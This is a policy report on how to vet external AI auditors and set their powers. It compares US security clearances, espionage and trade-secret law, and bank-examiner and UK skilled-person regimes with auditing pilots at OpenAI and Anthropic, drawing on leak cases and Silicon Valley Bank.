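The US backs its clearances with criminal law. Under the Espionage Act, a person who gives national defence information to someone not entitled to it faces up to ten years in prison for each offence. Passing it to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty. A separate law allows up to five years for knowingly taking classified documents to an unauthorised place, even if nobody else sees them.

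Before seeing anything classified, each person also signs a non-disclosure agreement with the government. The agreement binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing. By comparison, the ordinary confidentiality duty in one of OpenAI's contract excerpts lasts two years.

Publication rules are stricter for people with access to compartmented information. They must submit any writing that might draw on that information to the government for review before showing it to others. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had signed a similar promise, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from the book, although the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that it contained nothing classified.

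The standard agreement for compartmented information gives the government 30 working days to answer, while OpenAI's excerpts set no deadline. Even so, five former officials sued in 2019, complaining that the review system was vague and slow, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2021. These rules would be a heavy burden for an auditor whose work depends on timely publication.

### Company secrets are not classified

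These penalties and duties apply only to information that is classified or, under the Espionage Act, connected with national defence. The Security Executive Agent defines classified information as information that needs protection under a presidential order on secrecy or the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The current order, Executive Order 13526, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. An AI company normally trains its models for itself, so the secrets involved in an audit, such as weights and training methods, belong to the company and aren't covered by the order. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* likewise describes the industrial security programme, under which contractors hold clearances, as protecting classified information that governments release to contractors.

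An evaluator with a Top Secret clearance who told a competitor how Anthropic trains its models would break a contract with Anthropic and might commit trade secret theft, but the same would be true without the clearance. The lifelong duty to the government that comes with a clearance doesn't cover Anthropic's methods. The Espionage Act is not strictly limited to classified information, but courts have generally applied it to information that the government itself keeps closely guarded.

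A clearance does give the evaluator one indirect reason to be careful with a company's secrets. The guideline on protected information covers proprietary information, so an evaluator who mishandles it could lose their clearance. That loss would be serious for a government contractor but would matter much less to an academic who needs the clearance for a single project.

US trade secret law already provides prison terms of up to 10 years for commercial theft and 15 years for theft that benefits a foreign government. Prosecutors used it in 2024 to charge Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of copying files about the company's AI chips and data centres. But the commercial theft offence requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner economically, so an auditor who sent documents to a newspaper out of conviction might not have committed it.

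Congress could strengthen this protection without granting anyone a security clearance. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would make it a crime to send trade secrets out of the country without authorisation or to incite their theft.

Nuclear weapons are an important exception, because US law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, no matter who worked it out. A model might therefore produce legally restricted material even though its weights are unclassified. Export controls can also apply to some model outputs.

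The government can also apply the same vetting standards to people who have no access to classified information. Its guidelines cover "sensitive positions", whose holders work for or in support of an agency and could seriously harm national security. An agency that hired outside experts to test AI models might designate their jobs as sensitive. The experts would then go through clearance-level checks, but the agency would still need a contract requiring them to keep the developer's secrets. If a company invites an evaluator privately, there is no agency to make that designation.

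### Where AI testing already needs cleared people

Clearances are most useful when the test depends on classified knowledge. A tester who doesn't know which details of a weapon design are difficult and secret may not recognise a dangerous answer. When OpenAI released its model o1 in 2024, it acknowledged that it had tested the model's nuclear knowledge with unclassified information only, and that a full assessment would require work with the US Department of Energy.

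Anthropic worked with the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US nuclear stockpile. Government experts tested Claude in a classified setting and gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its own staff could use. Anthropic then built a classifier to separate worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as students asking about reactors. In preliminary tests, the classifier was right 96 per cent of the time. The weapons secrets stayed with people already cleared to see them, so Anthropic did not need clearances for its whole safety team.

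In November 2024 the US institute now called CAISI set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce covers nuclear, biological and cyber risks, among others. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to pre-release testing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

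Government testers don't all need high clearances. In its job advertisements, the UK AI Security Institute has typically required a basic personnel check and strongly preferred people eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which is below SC. Only some roles have needed more. Staff at the institute can therefore test unreleased models with less vetting than a civil servant needs for regular access to SECRET files.

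Cyber testing in the US has become more secretive. A June 2026 executive order set up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold. Participating developers then offer those models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the framework, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details remained confidential.

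Secrecy is reasonable for a test whose questions would help attackers. But it means outside researchers need a clearance to check whether the test's threshold is sensible, and they can't then freely publish their conclusions. An auditor who used classified tests on a company's unreleased model could need permission from both the government and the developer to publish.

### Proposals to vet AI researchers and auditors

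Official proposals in 2025 and 2026 mostly aimed to protect AI companies from spies and dealt with auditors only in passing. In 2025 Congress considered a provision for an AI security playbook, a set of government recommendations for protecting advanced models. ClearanceJobs reported that the provision listed clearance decisions alongside protections for model weights and measures against insider threats. According to MeriTalk, a related bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency recommend personnel vetting as one defence against insiders.

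The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, went a little further by giving defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships may include help with vetting staff. The memorandum does not offer clearances to company employees or mention independent auditors.

In August, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence supported faster clearance decisions, or one-time briefings on classified material, for leading AI vendors and researchers, to help them recognise foreign threats. It also told intelligence officials to plan two-way exchanges of information with AI developers and others, including academic and nonprofit researchers. A classified briefing might help an auditor, for example by describing how a foreign service had tried to recruit laboratory staff, but it would not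 help a company decide whether to trust that auditor with its model weights.

Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (July 2026) has the most detailed proposal for vetting inside AI companies. It concerns foreign employees, but its three levels of vetting could easily apply to embedded evaluators. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and be screened against government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or cyberattacks would also be asked about travel, business ties and continuing contacts with particular countries. The few who could move weights or disable a model's safeguards would go through a process close to the federal guidelines, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

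Under this scheme, a black-box tester at Apollo Research would probably need the middle level of checks, and an evaluator able to copy weights would need the highest. Companies would run more intrusive checks on people who could do more damage, and wouldn't need a government sponsor to do so. But they would need reliable information about foreign intelligence contacts, which the government has and they mostly lack. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive evidence and send the company only a recommendation. The company would then have to act without seeing the evidence, which raises the question of who should control access to auditing.

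Another proposal would use assessors who already work in secure facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's classified AI tests. These centres have technical staff and don't depend on AI companies for money, but they do depend on the government, whose tests they would be checking. They could give a technically competent second opinion on the classified tests, but the public would still have to take much of the testing on trust.

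### Does vetting prevent leaks?

Researchers can't give secrets to unvetted people and count how many leak them. They also can't know what rejected applicants would have done if cleared. The known cases of espionage are a biased sample, since the most careful spies may never be discovered.

Those cases still show some of the limits of a check before access. Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the US defence department, examined them in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) and found that 37 per cent of the offenders who began spying after 1990 had no clearance, which means that most had passed the government's vetting. Two-thirds had volunteered their services, so a check for existing recruitment might have found nothing.

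Millions of Americans have held clearances, and at most a few hundred are publicly known to have spied. Vetting may have kept out many others who would have spied, but the threat of prison and most people's honesty would also explain some of the low rate.

Screening for rare wrongdoers is hard. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 applicants intend to steal secrets, and that investigators identify 80 per cent of the thieves but wrongly reject 5 per cent of the honest applicants. They would stop eight thieves, let two through and reject about 500 honest people. These figures are invented, but any screening method has the same difficulty when offenders are rare. The trade-off could be better for the few dozen auditors with access to frontier models. Thieves might be more common among those applicants, because a foreign intelligence service that wanted the weights would have good reason to target them.

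The guidelines are best suited to catching the classic spy, who has foreign contacts, needs money and lies about it. Aldrich Ames of the CIA began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money. He later paid $540,000 in cash for a house while on a government salary. He passed two polygraph tests while spying, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. His case suggests that financial checks can be valuable if someone follows up on what they reveal. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center's *Adjudicative Desk Reference* (2014) has separate chapters on debt, gambling and affluence.

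Follow-up also failed in the case of Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance who posted intelligence documents to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. He did not leak them for money or for a foreign government. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had not reported everything they knew. Supervisors could have stopped much of the leak by enforcing the need-to-know rule.

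Vetting is much less likely to identify people who leak because they think secrecy is wrong. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, held a Top Secret clearance when he gave journalists documents about mass surveillance in 2013. Reality Winner, another cleared contractor, sent a news organisation a report on Russian election hacking in 2017. The guidelines state that there is "no positive test for allegiance". They list warning signs such as support for terrorism, espionage or political violence, but objecting to a government programme is not one of them.

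AI auditors may leak more often out of principle than because of foreign recruitment, since many of them took the job out of concern about what AI companies are doing. OpenAI's allegation against the three researchers it fired concerned information shared with a safety organisation. A clearance investigation looking for debt and foreign influence probably would not have predicted that dispute. A company could try to screen out people with strong views about AI risk, but it would lose many of the auditors most willing to report bad news.

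Carelessness is also hard to predict. Nghia Pho, a developer at the National Security Agency, took highly classified material home over about five years. He told the court that he wanted to work extra hours to improve his performance reviews. In March 2025 the US national security adviser mistakenly added a journalist to a group chat in which senior officials discussed an imminent attack on Yemen. The guidelines count past negligence against a person, but investigators have no negligence to find before someone's first mistake. An auditor with clean finances and no foreign ties could still paste an unreleased model's transcripts into the wrong window.

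## What do the rules for bank examiners offer as a model?

US law requires bank examiners, the officials who inspect banks for the government, to protect banks' commercial secrets, a duty that a security clearance doesn't impose. Examiners read a bank's most sensitive records, some of them work at the bank all year, and they must keep most of what they learn confidential. Few long-established jobs are so similar to that of an evaluator embedded in an AI company. The main difference is that examiners work for agencies that can force a bank to open its files and punish it for what they find.

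Three federal agencies examine banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, such as Goldman Sachs, and some state-chartered banks, largely through regional Reserve Banks like the one in New York. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most of the remaining state-chartered banks.

### How examiners work inside a large bank

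OCC examiners work full time at the largest and most complex banks. An examiner-in-charge leads the team at each midsize or large bank, and the OCC periodically moves these leaders to other banks to keep them objective, according to its examiner handbook, *Large Bank Supervision* (2018).

Each bank must have a full on-site examination every 12 or 18 months. At a large bank, the team builds this up from smaller pieces of work. Every quarter it reviews the financial statements and updates its view of the bank's risks. It also examines single products or functions, such as credit card lending, where it might cover bad loans, fraud, low introductory interest rates and poor disclosure to customers. Examiners who notice something unexpected can widen the work without the bank's consent if they record the change and take it to their own superiors. A bank never negotiates the scope of its examination,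 whereas Apollo and OpenAI negotiated the scope of an assessment and so could disagree about how much of a model's training it covered.

At the end of the cycle, the examiners send a report to the bank's board and rate the bank from 1 (least concern) to 5 (most concern). The main rating system, CAMELS, covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises the bank's deposit insurance premiums and can stop it from buying other banks. Customers can't look up the rating, but the agencies publish their evaluations of how well banks serve their local communities.

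The OCC's power to do all this dates to an 1864 law. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, an examiner can investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. If an affiliate refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and can lose its charter. Under a separate law, anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years.

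Banks pay for their own supervision through assessments that the Comptroller sets, and examiners' salaries come out of that money. A bank therefore funds its examiners but cannot choose them, bargain over their fee or stop paying. OpenAI, by contrast, offers to pay its outside assessors directly.

The same statute lets the Comptroller publish a bank's examination report if the bank hasn't followed the recommendations within 120 days. The Comptroller must first give the bank 90 days' notice. In practice, the agencies put pressure on banks mainly through formal enforcement orders, which they generally have to publish. The public usually learns that a bank has a serious problem when an agency acts on it, and hears little about what examiners found before then.

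### Secrecy that binds the bank too

The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, protect "confidential supervisory information". They define this as non-public information that the Fed creates or obtains while supervising, investigating or taking action against a bank, and anything derived from it. This includes examination reports, supervisory letters, confidential operating reports, and any part of a document that would reveal their contents, whoever holds it. For example, if a bank director emails a colleague that the Fed is unhappy with the bank's liquidity planning, that sentence is confidential supervisory information.

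The definition leaves out documents that the bank wrote for its own business purposes and keeps in its own files. The OCC's current rules refer instead to "non-public OCC information" and the FDIC's to "exempt records", but both generally require a bank to get the agency's approval before disclosing such material.

The Federal Reserve Board owns the information, even when a bank has a copy. The bank may share it with its own directors and staff, its affiliates, its lawyers and its auditors when the work requires it. The bank may show it to other contractors only if they need it for their job and sign an agreement, and it must keep a list of what it showed them. Anyone else has to persuade the Fed's general counsel that they have a "substantial need" that outweighs confidentiality. Someone who receives a subpoena for the information must tell the Fed and "respectfully decline" to answer, unless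 the Fed agrees or a federal court orders disclosure after giving the Fed a chance to object.

A bank with an excellent rating therefore can't advertise it, and a bank that thinks its examiner is wrong can't publish the examiner's letter to prove it. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts restrict the auditor much more than the company, which can still quote an assessment in its own announcements. If AI companies worked under the banking rule, neither side could release only the flattering results, but the public might not see any results at all.

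In a proposal to change its rules, the OCC (2026) gives two reasons for secrecy. First, examiners need to criticise banks frankly, and bankers need to admit problems without expecting to read about them in the press. Second, bad news could drive away customers and set off a bank run.

The argument about runs is specific to banking, where depositors can withdraw their money within hours, so publishing a weakness may cause a collapse. An AI company whose model fails a safety test may lose customers, but it usually won't collapse within days. The closest equivalent in AI is an unrepaired security flaw, which becomes more dangerous once attackers read about it. The argument about candour applies more directly to AI. Charnock and colleagues worry that AI company employees will move sensitive conversations elsewhere if outsiders are reading them.

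### What regulators are changing

In 2026 two of the three agencies proposed to loosen these rules. The OCC concluded that its current framework generally puts too much weight on confidentiality. It believes the rules make it harder for banks to do ordinary business and for the public to hold the agency accountable.

The FDIC's board approved its proposal on 25 June. According to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026), it would define confidential information as any FDIC information exempt from release under the Freedom of Information Act, including information derived from it. The OCC issued its own proposal in August, and comments on both closed on 5 October. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) explains that banks could share confidential information with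 affiliates, certain contractors and prospective merger partners without asking the regulator first. Contractors and merger partners would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the regulator could enforce in court, although the agreement is between two private companies.

Under the OCC's version, trade associations and nonprofits could also receive anonymised information to publish in aggregate or use in advocacy, as Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References* (2026) notes. AI companies could adopt something similar without a change in the law. An outside body could collect findings from several developers and report, for example, how many had failed to monitor every running copy of a model. But there are so few frontier companies that readers might easily guess which ones it meant.

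Both agencies would also relax secrecy for records more than 25 years old. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and any criticisms in them will no longer describe the bank. The same reasoning would support a much shorter wait for AI models, which companies replace within months.

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC have also changed how examiners handle highly sensitive material, such as network diagrams, detailed results of security tests and succession plans. Under their July *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026), a bank can flag such material, and examiners will then consider reading it on site or on the bank's own systems, or accepting a redacted version or a summary. The agencies promised to warn a bank within 72 hours of determining that someone has probably compromised its information.

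The agencies had reason to be careful, because more than a year before they introduced the new approach, the OCC had told Congress that intruders had gained access to highly sensitive information (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026). *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, guidance from the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, treats regulators themselves as targets and recommends screen-sharing, on-site review or access through firm-controlled systems.

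This is close to the arrangement in the AI pilots, where evaluators use the company's devices and premises. Under the banking agencies' approach, however, examiners can still obtain a document if they decide they need it for their records. The bank can object to the regulator, but it doesn't make the final decision.

### Duties on the examiner personally

Clearance adjudicators look for signs of disloyalty or weakness of character. The special rules for bank examiners deal mostly with money and jobs.

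Two criminal laws cover disclosure. Under section 1905 of the federal criminal code, a federal employee who reveals trade secrets or similar business information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The narrower section 1906 applies to any examiner, "public or private", who reveals the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans, according to the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*. It allows disclosure with permission from the regulator or the bank's board, by court order, or at the direction of Congress or one of its authorised committees. FindLaw's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* gives the maximum penalty as a fine and a year in prison. OpenAI's excerpts also have an exception for court orders, but an auditor would need the company's permission to answer a legislator's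 informal question.

An examiner who accepts a loan or gift from a bank they examine commits a crime and can no longer hold office as an examiner, under the statute *Acceptance of loan or gratuity by financial institution examiner* (OpenJurist). Congress later exempted ordinary credit cards and home mortgages because examiners need banking services themselves. Ethics rules generally bar OCC examiners, their spouses and their minor children from owning bank shares.

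The employment rule grew out of a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that the OCC's lead examiner at Riggs had advised against formal action over its weak controls on money laundering, and had then taken a senior job there. Congress responded the same year with a one-year ban, which the OCC, Federal Reserve, FDIC and OTS put into effect through *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005). For a year after leaving, a senior examiner may not take pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from certain banks they examined or certain related companies.

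Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Reserve's ban covers people who served as a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last twelve months at the Fed. PolicyRisk's *Title 12, §1820* summarises the sanctions as a bar from the banking industry for up to five years and a civil penalty of up to $250,000. An agency head can waive the ban in a particular case after certifying that the waiver won't harm the integrity of supervision.

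The ban still lets a junior examiner move straight to the bank, and a senior one join a competing bank or a consultancy. AI auditing would need a wider rule, because an evaluator who leaves a project at OpenAI may be most valuable to Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's pilots include cooling-off periods, but any sanctions for breaking them would have to come from a contract.

### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

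The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with a background in bank compliance, in October 2011 and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. She later alleged that her superiors pressed her to change that finding and that the New York Fed fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed denied this and said it had dismissed her over her performance.

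Segarra sued in October 2013. A federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014 without deciding whose account was right. The law protects examiners who report possible breaches of a law or regulation, but the judge ruled that the guidance Segarra relied on was only advisory. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2015.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and in September 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* released extracts. In one, a senior Fed official stationed at Goldman described Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The recordings support the view that some examiners were reluctant to confront Goldman, but they don't show why the New York Fed fired her. A study that the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 had already described a culture in which staff deferred to banks and avoided disagreeing with their bosses.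 That study was also confidential, and became public only through the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis.

A bank examiner's legal powers belong to the agency. Segarra could demand documents from Goldman, but she couldn't issue a finding that her managers rejected, and under the rules she had no way to tell the public about the disagreement. Apollo had fewer rights inside OpenAI, yet it could complain openly within weeks. An AI auditor that keeps the right to describe its working conditions is therefore freer to speak publicly than a government examiner.

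An international review of the OCC raised the same concern about closeness to management in 2013, and warned that resident examiners could miss problems common to several banks. It recommended moving resident examiners out of the biggest banks, particularly those who had been there for more than five years, according to American Banker's *Examiners-in-Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. The reviewers were experienced regulators from the US, Australia, Canada and Singapore, but they based their judgement on about a week of interviews and did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones. Jonathan Fiechter, who led the review, admitted that the change would be hard to make in regions with few national banks. The OCC still assigns full-time examiners to its largest banks.

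Anthropic's embedded evaluators may face the same pull, since their access is meant to be ongoing. But METR found its most interesting flaw at Anthropic by learning how the company's infrastructure worked, which took time on site. An auditing organisation could keep some of that knowledge by staying on and rotating its individual auditors, but only if it had enough qualified staff.

### The leak to Goldman Sachs

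Two years after Segarra's dismissal, confidential supervisory information leaked from the New York Fed to Goldman. Rohit Bansal had worked at the New York Fed for about seven years before he joined Goldman in July 2014. Post-employment rules barred him until February 2015 from taking a job at a bank he had examined, but Goldman put him to work advising that bank. Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the New York Fed, passed him confidential documents, and Bansal shared some of the material inside Goldman.

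Goldman discovered the problem that autumn, reported it and dismissed Bansal and his supervisor. New York's state banking regulator fined the firm $50 million in October 2015 and barred it for three years from new consulting work that required access to the state's confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve fined it another $36.3 million in August 2016. Bansal and Gross each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, theft of government property. Bansal received two years' probation and a $5,000 fine, and Gross received one year's probation and a $2,000 fine.

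The case exposed a gap in the one-year ban, which restricted who could pay Bansal but not what he worked on. In November 2016 the Federal Reserve extended the ban to more examiners and barred its former senior officials from representing financial firms before the Fed for a year after leaving.

The two people who broke the rules got probation, while the company that stood to benefit paid more than $86 million. If an evaluator carried Anthropic's training methods to OpenAI, Anthropic could sue under trade secret law, but no supervisor could penalize OpenAI or bar it from some of its business.

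Prosecutors might struggle to win even such modest criminal convictions again. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in a case about a different agency's leaked plans, that confidential regulatory information wasn't a "thing of value" under the theft law used against Bansal and Gross. The OCC now proposes to remove that law from its disclosure rules, partly because the threat of prosecution had discouraged banks from sharing information lawfully. It would refer leaks to prosecutors only in extraordinary circumstances. Sidley notes that the OCC could still impose civil and administrative penalties.

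### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. Seven weeks later Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of how the Fed had supervised the bank. The review included ratings, examination letters and other material that the Fed normally keeps secret.

Examiners had seen many of the problems, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Yet they had rated its management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, despite noting repeated weaknesses in its risk management. The bank's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Supervisors then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, but had not delivered it when the bank collapsed. Barr blamed the bank's managers first, but also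 found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was or forced it to fix the problems they identified.

Nobody can know whether publishing the findings earlier would have helped. Investors might have pressed the managers to act in 2021, or depositors might have run sooner. But because the findings were secret, nobody outside the bank and its regulators could ask why 31 remained open. An embedded evaluator who can report only to an AI company's managers and board would be in a weaker position than the Fed, which had the power to act on what it knew.

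The Fed owned the material, so it could publish it after the failure without the bank's consent, and what it published criticised its own staff. After an AI incident, an outside investigator would usually depend on the company to release the findings. METR and Redwood Research had the same difficulty even getting evidence when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

The Federal Reserve has since changed how it supervises banks, though not in the direction Barr's review suggested. In October 2025 it told examiners to concentrate on deficiencies that seriously threaten a bank and give less priority to procedural and documentation faults, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). It also plans to cut its Washington supervision division from nearly 500 posts to about 350 by the end of 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Fed’s Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%*,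 2025). Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told Congress that the Fed was replacing subjective judgements in the CAMELS system with clearer criteria (FindKnowDo, *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight*).

There is a case for fewer, more important findings, since a bank with 31 of them may lose sight of the two that matter. Other changes are harder to reconcile with examiners' independence. Price (2026) reported for Reuters that the Fed had invited banks to tell senior Fed staff about examiners who didn't follow the new standards. Fed leaders also told staff to stop "horizontal reviews", in which examiners look at the same issue at several similar large banks, unless the leaders consider them critically necessary. Banks had complained that these reviews were fishing expeditions.

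Bank examiners can compare several banks because their agency owns the information, but an auditor under OpenAI's 2025 contract terms may not be free to compare developers. The recent changes also show that officials can narrow an examiner's work for political reasons, much as a company can narrow an auditor's work for commercial reasons.

### Private reviewers with a regulator behind them

UK financial regulators can use private auditors without leaving them dependent on the company's goodwill. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or the Prudential Regulation Authority can require a financial firm to have a "skilled person" review a particular problem. The reviewer is usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm.

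The regulator decides what the review will cover. It can let the firm hire a reviewer whom the regulator has approved or, since 2013, appoint one itself. The firm pays either way. The reviewer reports to the regulator, which can use the findings to demand changes, order compensation or begin an investigation.

The FCA's rules also require a firm's contract with its reviewer to waive any duty of confidentiality that would stop the reviewer from giving relevant information or opinions to the regulator. The firm must give the reviewer reasonable help and access to its records, and the firm's contractors also have a legal duty to help. An AI company could already offer the same waiver in favour of a government institute. Without a regulator, however, the company could also decline, and even if it agreed, the institute could do little with what it learned.

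The public may still learn very little about what a review finds. In 2014 the FCA commissioned a section 166 review of how Royal Bank of Scotland's restructuring unit had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory delivered its report in September 2016 and found widespread inappropriate treatment of customers. The FCA argued that it couldn't lawfully publish the full report without consent. The BBC obtained a leaked copy in August 2017, the FCA released a summary that autumn, and Parliament's Treasury Committee published the whole report in February 2018. The people who could act on the report had received it, but customers who wanted to use it in their complaints had to wait until it was leaked and then published.

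### How AI auditors compare

The table sets the two banking models beside current practice at AI companies.

| | US bank examiner | UK skilled person | AI auditor in the 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Federal law | A regulator's order under UK law | The company's invitation and a contract |
| Who chooses the examiner | The regulator | The regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | The company; OpenAI also approves each Transluce evaluator |
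| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory assessments | The firm under review | OpenAI offers payment or covers costs; Transluce declined a fee |
| Who controls the findings | The regulator | The regulator, within limits on what it may publish | The auditor writes the report; OpenAI can request redactions, while Anthropic promises no editorial control |
| Who can act on them | The regulator, through orders, fines and, in extreme cases, loss of the bank's charter | The regulator | The company's managers and board; outsiders can only apply pressure |

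AI companies and auditors could adopt by contract many of the rules that apply to individual bank examiners. They could ban gifts, loans and shareholdings, rotate lead evaluators, and make cooling-off periods cover work for competitors. The contract could also require the auditor to report a security breach within 72 hours, let confidentiality expire when the information has lost its value, and forbid the company to quote an audit selectively. These measures would remove some conflicts of interest, but the company could refuse to renew the contract with an auditor who enforced them too strictly.

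Only a public authority can compel access, fine a company that receives leaked secrets, or impose criminal penalties on auditors who leak them. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can end access when the findings are unfavorable. An industry association could collect a levy and assign auditors to companies, which would weaken the link between the auditor and the company paying. But a company could leave the association, while a bank must accept supervision to keep operating as a bank.

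Public ownership of the findings restricts what auditors can say publicly, a problem the AI pilots have partly avoided. If a US regulator treated an AI audit like a bank examination, Apollo could no longer announce that its access was too narrow, and Transluce could not publish its own report. A law that introduced examiners for AI would need to preserve those rights explicitly, because the banking rules would remove them by default.

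Section 166 reviews are easier for a government to run than US-style examinations, because the regulator can hire specialists and needs only enough expertise of its own to frame the questions and judge the answers. The EU already has a version of this in its AI Act, which lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf and fine a developer that refuses access. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer still hires its own auditor.

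## Who should decide which auditors can be trusted?

Deciding whether to let an auditor into an AI company means judging whether the person might steal, leak or lose sensitive material, and whether they know the subject and are independent enough to report bad news. In most current arrangements the company makes both judgements. It has good reason to make the first carefully, because a security mistake could do it great harm. But it may gain from getting the second wrong, because a timid auditor is likely to write a more favourable report.

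### The company under audit

The main American policy on outside audits leaves this unchanged. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. OpenAI cited this White House accord when it announced its pilots.

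The accord set no deadlines at first, but on 3 December the White House published some for the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are still voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company that had no auditor on 3 December had four weeks to find one, which favours firms it already does business with.

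Anthropic has published some criteria for choosing evaluators. It wants them to understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face.

The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic also decides who meets them. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture to bring Claude to business customers, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier companies. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition, although the partnership may matter little to a firm of its size. Hugging Face hosts open models that compete with Claude, so it might have a motive to be too harsh.

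*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposals on auditors' independence. It recommends that companies stop choosing and paying their own auditors before the sector grows much larger, because the practice has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. In the best-known case, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work in 2000, then collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year.

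Their proposed rules on money are fairly strict:

- Lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold.
- Payment should never depend on the result.
- Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting and should avoid relying heavily on any one client.
- Cooling-off periods should apply to people joining an auditor as well as to people leaving one.

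Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that these rules are hard to apply in a small field. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees usually counts as a threat to independence. An auditor that worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 per cent of its fees from every client, which is above both limits. The paper suggests that AI may need a higher threshold, and that recent employees of AI companies could take narrow technical roles on an audit without leading it.

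Limits on fees don't help when the auditor takes no fee. METR says it accepts no funding from frontier companies, and Transluce declined payment from OpenAI, but both still need companies to invite them back. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that this hope of future access already shapes evaluations, and that AEF-1, the forum's standard on working conditions, can't address it. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator is assessing a company where he used to work and his sister still does. Midway through the evaluation, she offers him a job at four times his salary.

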